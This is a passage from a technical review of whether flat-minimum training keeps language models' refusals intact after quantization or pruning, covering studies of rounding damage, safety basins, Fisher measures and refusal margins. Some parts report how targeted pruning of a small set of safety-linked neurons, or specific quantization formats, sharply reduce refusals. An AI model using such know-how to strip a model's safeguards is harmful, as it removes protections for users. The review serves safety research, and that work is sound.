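| AdamW | 23.12 | 23.94 | 3.55% | 34.03 | 37.81 | 11.12% |
| AdamW with SAM | 23.12 | 23.94 | 3.58% | 33.80 | 37.34 | 10.46% |
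| SGD | 24.17 | 25.25 | 4.46% | 37.77 | 43.24 | 14.46% |
| SGD with SAM | 24.17 | 25.27 | 4.53% | 37.82 | 43.33 | 14.56% |

On Pythia-70M, rounding raised the loss by 0.104 after training with Muon and by 0.097, about 7% less, after training with FP-SOMA, a sharpness-aware version of Muon. The gap between the two percentage rises is nearly three times the spread between training runs, so it is probably real, although FP-SOMA was the best of seven perturbed versions of Muon. Random shifts didn't help, and neither did adding SAM to plain gradient descent (SGD).

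SAM appears to have helped AdamW by a similar amount, and a variant of SAM lowered the rise slightly further, to 10.39%. But the SAM runs on Pythia-70M used a learning rate about 40% higher than the AdamW runs, and a higher learning rate can reduce rounding damage without any perturbation. The Muon comparison avoids this problem because both versions used the same learning rate.

The apparent gain on nanoGPT is an artefact of using percentages. Geetika and colleagues point out that FP-SOMA had the smaller rise only because its model was worse to begin with. After rounding, the two models were almost identical. Similarly, a model that complies more often before compression can show a smaller rise in ASR without being any safer afterwards.

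A larger radius might protect the weights better. Geetika and colleagues chose each radius for its full-precision performance in a short trial run, which gave $\rho = 0.0003$ for FP-SOMA on Pythia-70M. On nanoGPT they used 0.01, over 30 times as large, and the compressed model was still no better, but the two models differ in too many ways for this to show whether a larger radius helps.

### Learning rates and curvature in larger models

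Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) studied much larger models in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, with up to 32 billion weights and up to 15 trillion tokens of training. They used GPTQ to round the weights of hundreds of saved checkpoints from six open training projects to 3 and 4 bits. They measured the damage as the rise in loss divided by the original loss, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 counts as 5%.

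One of the models, SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens before the rate decayed towards zero. The rounding damage rose early in training, stayed fairly steady for most of the constant phase, and then rose sharply during the decay, while the full-precision loss improved. Earlier studies had attributed this damage to the growing amount of training data. To test whether the data or the decay was responsible, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights and started the decay at different points between 12 and 82 billion tokens. The damage after the decay was about the same each time.

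Higher learning rates reduced the damage. Peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar full-precision losses, but the model trained at the higher rate degraded less when its weights were rounded. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also helped. Averaged checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate had a higher loss at full precision than checkpoints trained with a decaying rate, but a lower loss at 3 bits. Image classifiers show a similar pattern with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4). *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated* (Xia, Pang and Deng, 2025) reports gains of 0.75 percentage points from weight averaging and 1.39 from training with noise modelled on rounding errors.

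Flatness could explain these results. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the curvature of the overall loss in their models with 160 million weights. Early in the constant phase, the largest curvature rose briefly while the others stayed small. During the decay, all the curvatures rose, and their sum, $\text{tr}(H)$, closely followed the rounding damage, as expected from the estimate for random errors, $\tfrac12 e^2\,\text{tr}(H)$.

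The experiments with different learning rates fit the same estimate. At higher rates, rounding moved the weights further, but the loss rose less because the surrounding region was flatter. For example, if a higher rate made the typical error 20% larger but halved the trace, the expected increase in loss would be 28% smaller, since $1.2^2 \times 0.5 = 0.72$.

This evidence is correlational, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues call the causal link a hypothesis. The learning rate affects weight size and model quality as well as curvature, and they measured curvature only in the small models. The Muon experiment kept the learning rate fixed and added only the perturbation, and the benefit was small. Perhaps SAM barely changed the trace in that experiment, or perhaps flatness explains only part of the learning rate's effect.

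In SmolLM3, training on reasoning greatly increased the damage from 3-bit rounding, but fine-tuning on instructions and then on preferences brought it down again. Developers usually teach refusals in these last stages, which therefore don't necessarily make a model more fragile overall, although this result doesn't show how well its refusals survive.

### The Pythia-160m checkpoints

Armstrong examined a single model more closely, rounding all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160m. The percentages in the table are rises in perplexity after rounding:

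| Training step | Full-precision perplexity | 4-bit rise | 8-bit rise | Learning rate, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 42.8 | 5.9% | 0.06% | 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 35.7 | 9.1% | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| 70,000 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% | 57.2% |
| 83,000 | 34.4 | 19.1% | 0.11% | 44.3% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% | 29.0% |
| 120,000 | 34.9 | 158.4% | 0.56% | 15.7% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% | 10.0% |

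Between step 70,000 and the end of training, the damage from 4-bit rounding grew from 11% to 517%, but full-precision perplexity barely changed, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed this.

The damage from 8-bit rounding stayed below 1%, but it also grew about sevenfold after step 70,000. Over the same steps, the rise in loss from 4-bit rounding grew about 17-fold, from 0.108 to 1.82. Growth at both precisions suggests that the coarse 4-bit grid was not the only cause. The model may have become more sensitive to errors in general, or the rounding errors may have grown.

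*When Flat Minima Fail* calls its minima flat without measuring the Hessian. The loss levelled off over the course of training, but a loss can do that without being flat in weight space. For example, if the loss is $\tfrac12 c x^2$ and the model is at $x = 0$, later training can raise the curvature $c$ from 1 to 100 while the model's loss stays at zero. A rounding error of 0.1 would then raise the loss by 0.5 instead of 0.005.

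There is some reason to think something like this happened. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues built their small models to Pythia's specifications and found that curvature rose steeply as the learning rate fell. If Pythia-160m behaved the same way, its last checkpoints were in a sharp region, and the audit is evidence that flatness matters rather than evidence against it. Measuring the trace at a dozen of its public checkpoints would settle whether it did.

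Armstrong argues that the damage rose sharply because the model had converged, since perplexity reached its lowest point at step 77,000, when the learning rate was still half its maximum. But the learning rate was falling the whole time, so we can't tell from a single run whether convergence or the falling rate caused the rise.

In a follow-up experiment that complicates these findings, Armstrong restarted training from step 70,000 and continued for 30,000 steps on the original schedule. The 4-bit damage was then 12.3%, compared with 47.0% at the same step of the original run. Both runs had the same learning rates, but the new one used about 8,000 tokens per step instead of 2 million. Armstrong attributes the smaller damage to the model seeing far less text. The smaller batches also made the gradients much noisier, which may have kept the weights out of sharp regions. The new run's full-precision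 perplexity was worse, at 44.0.

Two other schedules gave mixed results. Returning to the maximum learning rate every 10,000 steps increased the damage to 16.7%. This may be due to decay rather than to the high rates, because step 100,000 comes at the end of a cycle, when the rate has just decayed. Short bursts at five times the maximum rate reduced the damage in the calmer periods after them to 5.3%, compared with 7.7% for the original schedule over the same steps. The model's final perplexity was 76.0, but Armstrong measured it in the middle of a burst.

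### SAM during pruning: SAFE

Rounding experiments resemble the situation of a developer who publishes a model and leaves the compression to others. The pruning experiments mostly don't, because they apply SAM while removing the weights. SAFE, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, developed, looks for weights that are both sparse and flat:

$$\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert_0 \le d}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

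where $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights and $d$ is the number to keep. The method maintains a second copy of the weights, $z$, which is always sparse, and a running record $u$ of how far the two copies disagree. Each training step combines a SAM gradient with a pull towards the sparse copy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\big[\nabla L(\theta+\hat\epsilon) + \kappa\,(\theta - z + u)\big]$$

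where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the pull. Every few steps, SAFE rebuilds $z$ from the $d$ largest entries of $\theta + u$, sets the rest to zero, and adds $\theta - z$ to $u$. A weight of 0.03 that $z$ has dropped is pulled towards zero, and harder each time it fails to move. But its entry in $\theta + u$ also grows, so a weight that the loss strongly resists losing can win back its place. By the end of training, most of the weights due for deletion are already close to zero, which makes the final error $\Delta$ much shorter than in ordinary magnitude pruning.

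SAFE could therefore work by flattening the loss or by making the error smaller. Lee and colleagues compared SAFE on image classification with ADMM, a similar method without the sharpness term. With 90% of the weights removed from a ResNet-20 network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.9% with ADMM and 93.4% with SAFE. The figures were 90.0% and 92.6% at 95% sparsity, and 73.7% and 79.6% at 99.5%.

Some of that gain may come from SAFE's schedule rather than from flatness, because SAFE gradually strengthened the pull during these runs. With a constant pull, its accuracy fell to 92.1% at 90% sparsity and 90.8% at 95%, less than one percentage point above ADMM. Unless the ADMM runs used a similar schedule, the schedule contributed more than the sharpness term at these two sparsities.

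For language models, Lee and colleagues pruned one transformer block at a time using 128 samples of web text. The loss they flattened was the reconstruction error, which measures how far a block's output moves from that of the original block, so these results don't directly test the flatness of the overall loss. SAFE+ is a version that uses Wanda's scores to decide which weights to keep. The table gives perplexity on WikiText:

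| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 50% removed | LLaMA-2-7B, 60% removed | LLaMA-3-8B, 50% removed | LLaMA-3-8B, 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 16.03 | 1,864 | 134.2 | 5,335 |
| Wanda | 6.92 | 10.75 | 9.71 | 22.06 |
| ALPS | 6.87 | 9.55 | 9.05 | 14.03 |
| SAFE | 6.78 | 9.20 | 9.59 | 15.90 |
| SAFE+ | 6.56 | 8.30 | 8.62 | 12.18 |

The unpruned models scored 5.47 and 6.23. Both versions of SAFE did far better than magnitude pruning, and SAFE+ was the best method in every column. On LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, SAFE+ increased the loss about 23% less than Wanda did.

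It is unclear how much of this comes from flatness, because the comparison doesn't include a version of SAFE with the radius set to zero. The closest substitute is ALPS, which also works towards a sparse copy but has no sharpness term. Plain SAFE did better than ALPS on LLaMA-2-7B and worse on LLaMA-3-8B.

Pruning gradually also seems to matter a great deal. When Lee and colleagues combined SAM with magnitude pruning in several abrupt rounds, LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity had a perplexity of 176 on WikiText, far worse than the 16.03 from magnitude pruning without SAM. On C4, which supplied the training samples, perplexity was better with SAM, at 18.3 compared with 21.3. SAM evidently couldn't make up for the sudden deletions, and the model may have overfitted to the sample text.

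CrAM trains for compression more directly, by pruning a perturbed copy of the model at each step and training on that copy's loss. On ResNet-20 it was unreliable alone, with 69.5% accuracy at 98% sparsity, but adding the ordinary gradient raised its accuracy to 91.8%, compared with 89.6% for SAFE. When Lee and colleagues added the gradient of a pruned copy to SAFE, its accuracy at 99.5% sparsity rose from 79.6% to 85.9%. This gain from training on the actual compression error was about as large as the gain from replacing ADMM with SAFE.

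### SAM before, during and after pruning: AdaSAP

AdaSAP starts earlier. Bair, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*, tested it only on vision models, removing whole channels (groups of weights that produce one feature of an image) instead of single weights. Before and during pruning, each channel $i$ gets its own perturbation radius, which depends on an importance score $s_i$ such as the length of its weights:

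$$\rho_i = \rho_{\max} - \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}\,(\rho_{\max}-\rho_{\min})$$

AdaSAP gives less important channels a larger radius, so training concentrates on making the loss insensitive to the channels that pruning is likely to remove. After pruning, it continues training with the same radius for every channel.

The table shows results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last two columns give results for photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults.

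| Share of weights removed | Magnitude pruning | AdaSAP | Magnitude pruning, corrupted images | AdaSAP, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 24% | 77.3% | 78.3% | 40.7% | 43.2% |
| 56% (magnitude) or 60% (AdaSAP) | 76.8% | 77.3% | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| 80% | 73.8% | 74.6% | 35.3% | 37.3% |

AdaSAP gained between 0.4 and 1 percentage point on ordinary images and about 2 points on corrupted ones. However, its lightly pruned network was more accurate than the original unpruned one, which scored 77.3%. SAM often improves accuracy without any compression, so some of the gain at every sparsity may be unrelated to pruning.

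The varying radii seem to matter more than SAM itself. With 80% of the weights removed by a different pruning rule, ordinary training scored 73.56% and plain SAM 73.62%. AdaSAP scored 74.38% in a version that used plain SAM after pruning. Part of that difference comes from the pruning rule, since magnitude pruning with ordinary training already scored 73.80%. The result is consistent with the case for perturbing selected weights, but doing so requires knowing which weights will be removed. A developer could guess which ones magnitude pruning will remove, but rounding changes nearly all the weights.

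Of these experiments, AdaSAP's first phase is the closest to what a developer could do before publishing a model. But the accuracy figures come after a long period of retraining, which someone who prunes a downloaded model may well skip. Bair and colleagues also measured sharpness before and after pruning, without retraining. When they removed roughly 60% of the weights, sharpness rose from 0.037 to 0.039 with AdaSAP and from 0.039 to 0.044 with ordinary training and the other pruning rule.

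## Does a flat safety loss predict which compressed models keep refusing?

Compressed models can refuse less often even when their general quality holds up, so a flat overall loss may not be enough to protect refusals. The clearest evidence is Kadadekar's audit of six models in up to seven GGUF formats (the file formats of llama.cpp) and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while its quality score fell by no more than 2, or rose. The worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, refused 68 points less often than the original, although its replies scored 8.5 points higher for similarity to reference answers.

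| Format | Compressed versions | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal under the audit's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 4 bits or more | 22 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The result for the 3-bit case varies with how refusals are counted, since the judge measured a change of less than 10 points. But seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden dangers, so the pattern doesn't depend on one borderline model. Each of the 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others.

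Kaya found the same problem when measuring a loss, the NLL of harmless replies, instead of a similarity score. The 4-bit format MXFP4 raised this loss in Qwen2.5-3B by 0.265 per token, nearly twice as much as the default 4-bit format did, yet only the default format made the model continue harmful replies more often. In Llama-3.2-3B, half the default rounding error raised the loss by just 0.005 but still cut compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. A flat overall loss can limit how much that loss rises, but in these models a small rise did not mean that refusals stayed the same.

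Kadadekar also checked whether internal measurements of 17 of the models could identify the dangerous ones. In each layer examined, the audit selected the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Those neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was true in safe and dangerous versions alike, so the figure could not distinguish between them. Changes in the model's internal refusal direction and in its uncertainty about the first token could not do so either.

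A score based on changes in the wording of refusals flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, and cleared 23 of 45 compressed versions. However, Kadadekar calibrated the score on those same versions. Computing it also requires running the compressed model on harmful requests, and a developer who has done that could count the refusals directly.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured refusals directly as they shifted a model's weights. They drew a random direction $\hat d$, scaled it so that its length in each layer matched the length of that layer's weights, and recorded the ASR of the model $\theta + \alpha\hat d$ for different values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every layer has moved by a tenth of its own length. In four open chat models, the ASR stayed low over a range of small shifts and then jumped abruptly.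 They called the low-ASR region the safety basin.

Their VISAGE score summarizes the basin as an average safety margin:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[100 - \text{ASR}(\alpha)\big], \qquad \alpha \text{ uniform between } -0.5 \text{ and } 0.5$$

Their definition restricts this average to points where the ASR is below 100%. They used 80 harmful requests, searched the replies for refusal phrases and averaged over three random directions. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3, although another of their tables lists 77.4 for Vicuna.

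Peng and colleagues tried to predict damage from fine-tuning and did not test compression. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama and 89.2% for Vicuna. They ranked the two models correctly, but both had lost most of their refusals.

VISAGE has two weaknesses as a predictor for compression. First, more than four fifths of the range it covers lies beyond the default 4-bit rounding error, which Kaya measured at about 0.09 of the length of each weight matrix. Second, because it counts only points where the ASR is below 100%, it can fail to reflect the width of the basin. Suppose one model has an ASR of 10% out to $\alpha = 0.08$ and 100% beyond, while another has an ASR of 20% out to 0.4. The first scores 90 and the second 80, yet a random error as long as the 4-bit one would push only the first out of its basin. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE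 as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure.

The score depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as well as on the weights. Removing the system prompt lowered the score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 from 74.1 to 20.8.

A model's ASR can stay flat across a wide basin while its safety loss rises. Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored a model's written answers as right or wrong, but a smooth, continuous landscape when they measured likelihoods. Suppose a model chooses between a refusal and a compliant opening, and the refusal's score is higher by 5. If a weight shift cuts that lead to 1, the refusal's NLL rises from 0.007 to 0.31, but a model that always picks the more likely token still refuses, so the ASR doesn't change. Another small shift could then reverse the choice.

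The two groups disagree about whether only safety has basins. Peng and colleagues found that general ability peaked at the original weights and declined gradually away from them, while Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics and coding too. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for basic language ability. In the Mistral model it was much narrower, so weight changes of the same size could damage refusals before basic language ability in one model but not in another.

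### A narrower basin in some directions

Testing a model along random directions in weight space can miss the directions in which it quickly becomes unsafe. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared two directions in Llama-2-7B. The alignment direction is the difference between the weights of the aligned and unaligned models, and the harmful direction is the one in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. The model stayed safe over long moves along the alignment direction but quickly became unsafe along the harmful one. They call this a "narrow safety basin".

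They attribute the danger to the harmful direction being almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and their fine-tuning method penalizes all perpendicular movement. This explanation is too broad, because in a space with billions of dimensions nearly every random direction is also almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found random directions safe. The comparison does show that a basin's width along random directions can be a poor guide to its width along a chosen one, but it doesn't show whether a rounding error is more like a random direction or a chosen one.

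Later studies have used VISAGE mainly to compare fine-tuning methods. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, repaired refusals in models that had lost some of them during ordinary fine-tuning. Their update raises the loss on harmful content while using the curvature of the loss on useful content to avoid damaging it:

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}$$

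Dividing by the curvature makes the update larger where useful behaviour is less sensitive to it. This curvature comes mostly from the loss on useful content, and the update includes no term that favours a flat safety loss.

| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | Harmful replies, unshifted weights | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
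| Curvature-aware restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 |

SaLoRA protects safety-related features during fine-tuning. Before any shift, SaLoRA and the restoration method had similar rates of harmful replies, so their 24-point gap in VISAGE probably reflects a real difference in robustness to random shifts. This gap is the best evidence here that VISAGE can measure something the ordinary ASR does not.

A second study, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), found less sign of this. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on training examples with different gradient sizes. The aligned model scored 78.5, and the fine-tuned ones scored 65.5, 57.0 and 48.8. Their ASRs were 2.1%, 5.8%, 12.7% and 18.4%, respectively. The two measures put the models in the same order, as they also did for Llama-3.1-8B, so the ordinary ASR would have ranked these models equally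 well.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.1 after ordinary fine-tuning in the first study and 57.0 after fine-tuning on a random fifth of the same dataset in the second. The training settings differed, and the second study chose the range of shifts separately for each model. Neither study tested compressed models.

### Fisher measures of refusal sensitivity

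The Fisher information matrix gives a way to ask about a specific shift. It averages the products of gradients over prompts and replies:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

For a shift $\Delta$, the quantity $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ is, to first order, the mean squared change in the log-probability of a reply. Springer and colleagues use half of it to approximate the rise in the safety loss. This approximation holds only if the model already matches the desired replies, so that the average slope is zero and the Fisher matrix $F$ equals the Hessian.

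Springer and colleagues turned this quantity into an "overlap score" by inserting the weight change from fine-tuning, after using a random projection to reduce the dimensions of both the change and the gradients. In two small models, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from the harmless ones when all the weights were fine-tuned. It missed one dataset and showed no clear pattern with LoRA adapters. A developer could insert a rounding error in place of the fine-tuning change, although they did not try that.

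Because the changes are squared, opposite changes in two refusals add up instead of cancelling. The overlap score should therefore be better at predicting how many replies change than whether the model refuses more or less overall. In Kaya's experiments, 8-bit rounding changed the label on up to a tenth of prompts without significantly changing the overall refusal rate.

Springer and colleagues also argue that a favourable measurement at one point can't guarantee safety during fine-tuning. An update can start perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends its path towards them. Under their assumptions, the safety loss initially grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. They use "flat geometry" to mean a Fisher matrix that stays the same as the weights move, not low sharpness.

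This mechanism changes the path that training takes, so it doesn't apply to rounding, which involves no training. Only the simpler point, that structured shifts in the weights can line up with sensitive directions, may carry over.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a direct counterexample to the flatness hypothesis. They gave chat models extra refusal training and measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix in each part of the network. The training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers and brought the ASR to 0%. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary instructions. After this fine-tuning, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 59.6% with 10,000 extra refusal examples and 75.4% without them. The extra training did not protect Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose ASR was 67.5% with it and 63.6% without it.

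The hundredfold drop may partly reflect higher confidence, the route that Singh and colleagues called spurious. If training raises a refusal's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 in a two-way choice, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the score gap shrinks tenfold. The Fisher matrix uses the square of that gradient, which shrinks a hundredfold. Guo and colleagues also measured the drop on requests from the refusal training set, so the model may have been confident on familiar prompts rather than robust to small changes in its weights.

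Fine-tuning also increased sharpness in one output-side matrix of the last layer, by 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Using adaptive SAM for the ordinary fine-tuning lowered ASR from 59.6% to 42.1% on Llama and from 67.5% to 24.5% on Qwen. However, this flattens the loss on the later fine-tuning task, and the original developer usually doesn't control that fine-tuning.

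### The real rounding error against matched errors

Kaya held the size of the rounding error fixed to test the effect of its pattern. The study used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in two settings. In the forced start, the model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. In the free start, it answered 400 jailbreak prompts with no reply started for it.

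Only two of the models shifted significantly at 4 bits, and they shifted in opposite directions. According to the judge, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations after forced starts rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. By Kaya's own labels, the rate rose by 19.4 points, with a wide interval from 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with the jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, or by 10.3 points before rounding.

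Kaya then built several versions of each of these two models by adding altered copies of its rounding error to the original weights. Some copies had their entries shuffled within each group of 64 weights, and others replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same length. The rest kept the real pattern but reversed its sign, halved it or doubled it. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points:

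| Error | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit version | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six shuffled or Gaussian errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error, not just its size. The controls support that conclusion, but they don't show that rounding is an unusual kind of error. For Llama, the six random versions had a standard deviation of 5 points, so the real version was less than two standard deviations from their average. Another random error could plausibly have produced a shift that large. Qwen's real shift was more unusual, at nearly three standard deviations from the average.

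The random errors in Llama also suggest that some structure matters. The three shuffled versions, which kept the exact set of errors in each group, lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, while the three Gaussian versions raised it by 2.5.

### What a reversible effect means for curvature

Reversing an error reverses only the first-order damage, so Kaya's reversed errors make it possible to separate slope from curvature approximately. If $r(a)$ is the shift in behaviour when the error has size $a$, then

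$$r(a) \approx b\,a + c\,a^2, \qquad b = \frac{r(1)-r(-1)}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{r(1)+r(-1)}{2}$$

For Llama, $b$ is −7.0 and $c$ is −3.3, so curvature could explain about a third of the 10.3-point drop, though the interval for $c$ reaches zero. For Qwen, $b$ is 4.6 and $c$ is 1.6, so curvature could explain about a quarter of the shift.

The doubled errors suggest an even smaller role for curvature. At $a = 2$, the formula predicts shifts of −27.2 points for Llama and +15.6 for Qwen. The measured shifts were −17.8 and +10.7, much closer to the −14.0 and +9.2 that the linear part alone predicts. Neither model shows the fourfold growth that pure curvature would produce, although a refusal rate must stay between 0% and 100% and need not follow the loss exactly.

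In Llama, the curvature-like part of the effect, which stays the same when the direction is reversed, made the model refuse more. This also contradicts the usual account, in which moving in either direction from the minimum of a safety loss should weaken refusals.

A more basic problem is that sharpness is measured on the original model, so it has the same value for every compressed copy and can't predict which one will fail. Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations rose by 6.2 points with the default format and 4.8 with AWQ, but fell by 0.7 with MXFP4 and 1.2 with llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, though neither decrease was significant.

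Overlap between the errors explains only some of this. In Llama, GPTQ's error had a cosine of about 0.32 with the default error and was 1.2 times as long, so it contained roughly 0.38 of the default error. On Kaya's fitted line, that part would lower compliance by 2.7 points, and the measured drop was 5.2 points (interval 1.2 to 9.2). MXFP4's error had a cosine of only 0.07 with the default error but lowered compliance by 16 points, so it must have affected refusals through other directions.

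Flatness could still predict how large such shifts tend to be. If training makes the safety loss less steep in every direction, the linear effect of every quantizer should shrink, though nobody could say in advance which quantizers would raise the ASR. This claim is weaker than the usual flatness hypothesis, and Kaya's three models are too few to test it. To predict whether a particular copy's ASR will rise or fall, a developer needs the slope along that copy's actual quantization error, measured on prompts outside the training set.

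| Measure | Uses the actual compression error | Distinguishes an error from its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | No | No |
| VISAGE | No | No |
| Fisher overlap score | Yes | No |
| Slope along the error, on new prompts | Yes | Yes |

### Margins as a rival predictor

A model's full-precision margins may identify vulnerable refusals with less trouble than curvature. Let $m$ be the lead of the refusal over its alternative, and $\sigma$ the typical change that rounding makes to that lead. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models the chance that a decision flips as

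$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. A lead of $2\sigma$ gives about a 2% chance of a flip. In 30 combinations of quantizer and reward model (a model that scores replies), between 89% and 100% of flips occurred where the lead was below $2\sigma$. The formula did worse for models acting as judges, predicting that 23.6% of decisions would flip in a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B when 37.6% did.

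*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that flips were similarly concentrated in two models that answer fixed-choice questions. In one, the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and those questions accounted for at least 86% of the flips in every format. Kaya cites a comparison by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that were weakest at full precision were the ones that broke.

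The formula depends on the size of the margin as well as its flatness. A flatter margin lowers $\sigma$, while stronger refusal training raises $m$, and halving $\sigma$ has the same effect as doubling $m$. A model with steep but very large margins could therefore keep refusing better than a model with flat but small ones.

The number of refusals near the boundary also matters. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) argues that the density of margins near zero determines how many decisions change. Two models that both refuse 98% of harmful requests have the same ASR before compression, even if one has nearly all its margins above 5 and the other has a third of them below 1.

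### Weights that refusals need under pruning

Pruning experiments show that refusals can depend on a small part of a network. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, removed neurons and input channels that their tests linked to safety but not to general ability. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% of the units raised the average attack success rate from 15.5% to 86.5%, while average accuracy on six ability tests fell from 61.2% to 57.6%.

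Which units were removed mattered much more than how many. In Llama-2-7B-chat, removing 1.3% of the units, again chosen for their link to safety, raised the attack success rate without a system prompt from 18% to 84%, while removing 14.8% that seemed redundant raised it only to 19%.

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights regardless of what they do, so its effect on refusals depends on whether the weights they need are small. Chhabra and Khalili found that deleting half of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights by magnitude nearly quadrupled the ASR, while Wanda barely changed it. This suggests that many of the weights needed for refusals are small but multiply large inputs.

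Pruning can also increase refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes parts of a model linked to unsafe replies. The method raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2% without fine-tuning. It made the first token of an unsafe reply less likely and standard refusal phrases more likely. As with rounding, knowing how much of a model has changed isn't enough to tell whether it will refuse more or less often.

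For pruning, the slope term is easy to write down. The lead of a refusal changes by approximately

$$-\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{deleted}} w_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial w_i}$$

A developer could calculate this for several sparsities before publishing a model, because magnitude pruning always deletes the smallest weights. The calculation may be inaccurate at 50% sparsity, because pruning then moves a model about three times as far as 4-bit rounding does, and Kaya tested the linear response only up to twice the rounding error.

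No known published study has tested a flattened safety loss under magnitude pruning. In the closest work, SAFE, Lee and colleagues flattened a general loss while pruning and tested accuracy and perplexity, but not refusals. The argument that flattening the safety loss would protect refusals from magnitude pruning is therefore still theoretical.

### A fair test

The ShaPO experiments measured the curvature of safer models without compressing them, and Liu and colleagues counted harmful replies at 4 bits without measuring curvature. Testing whether curvature predicts refusal after compression requires measuring curvature and counting the compressed models' harmful replies, on enough models to calculate a correlation. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 with ten models to be statistically significant at the 5% level, but only 0.36 with thirty.

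The models should come from the same starting weights but differ in sharpness. Varying the learning rate, the perturbation radius and the length of training would produce such a set. The experimenters would keep only the models that refuse equally often at full precision, on both harmful and harmless requests. Otherwise, a model that had simply learned to refuse more would look flatter and more durable. The analysis should also control for the margins to test whether sharpness predicts anything beyond them.

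Each model needs the same sharpness measurements for its safety loss and its overall loss. The largest curvature would measure sharpness by SAM's own standard. The average rise in loss under random weight shifts as large as a real compression error would be closer to the effect of rounding. Both measurements should account for the scale of the weights. The test prompts should not appear in the training data, because a memorized refusal can have almost no gradient. If the sharpness of the overall loss predicts damage to refusals as well as the sharpness of the safety loss does, flattening the safety loss separately would be hard to justify.

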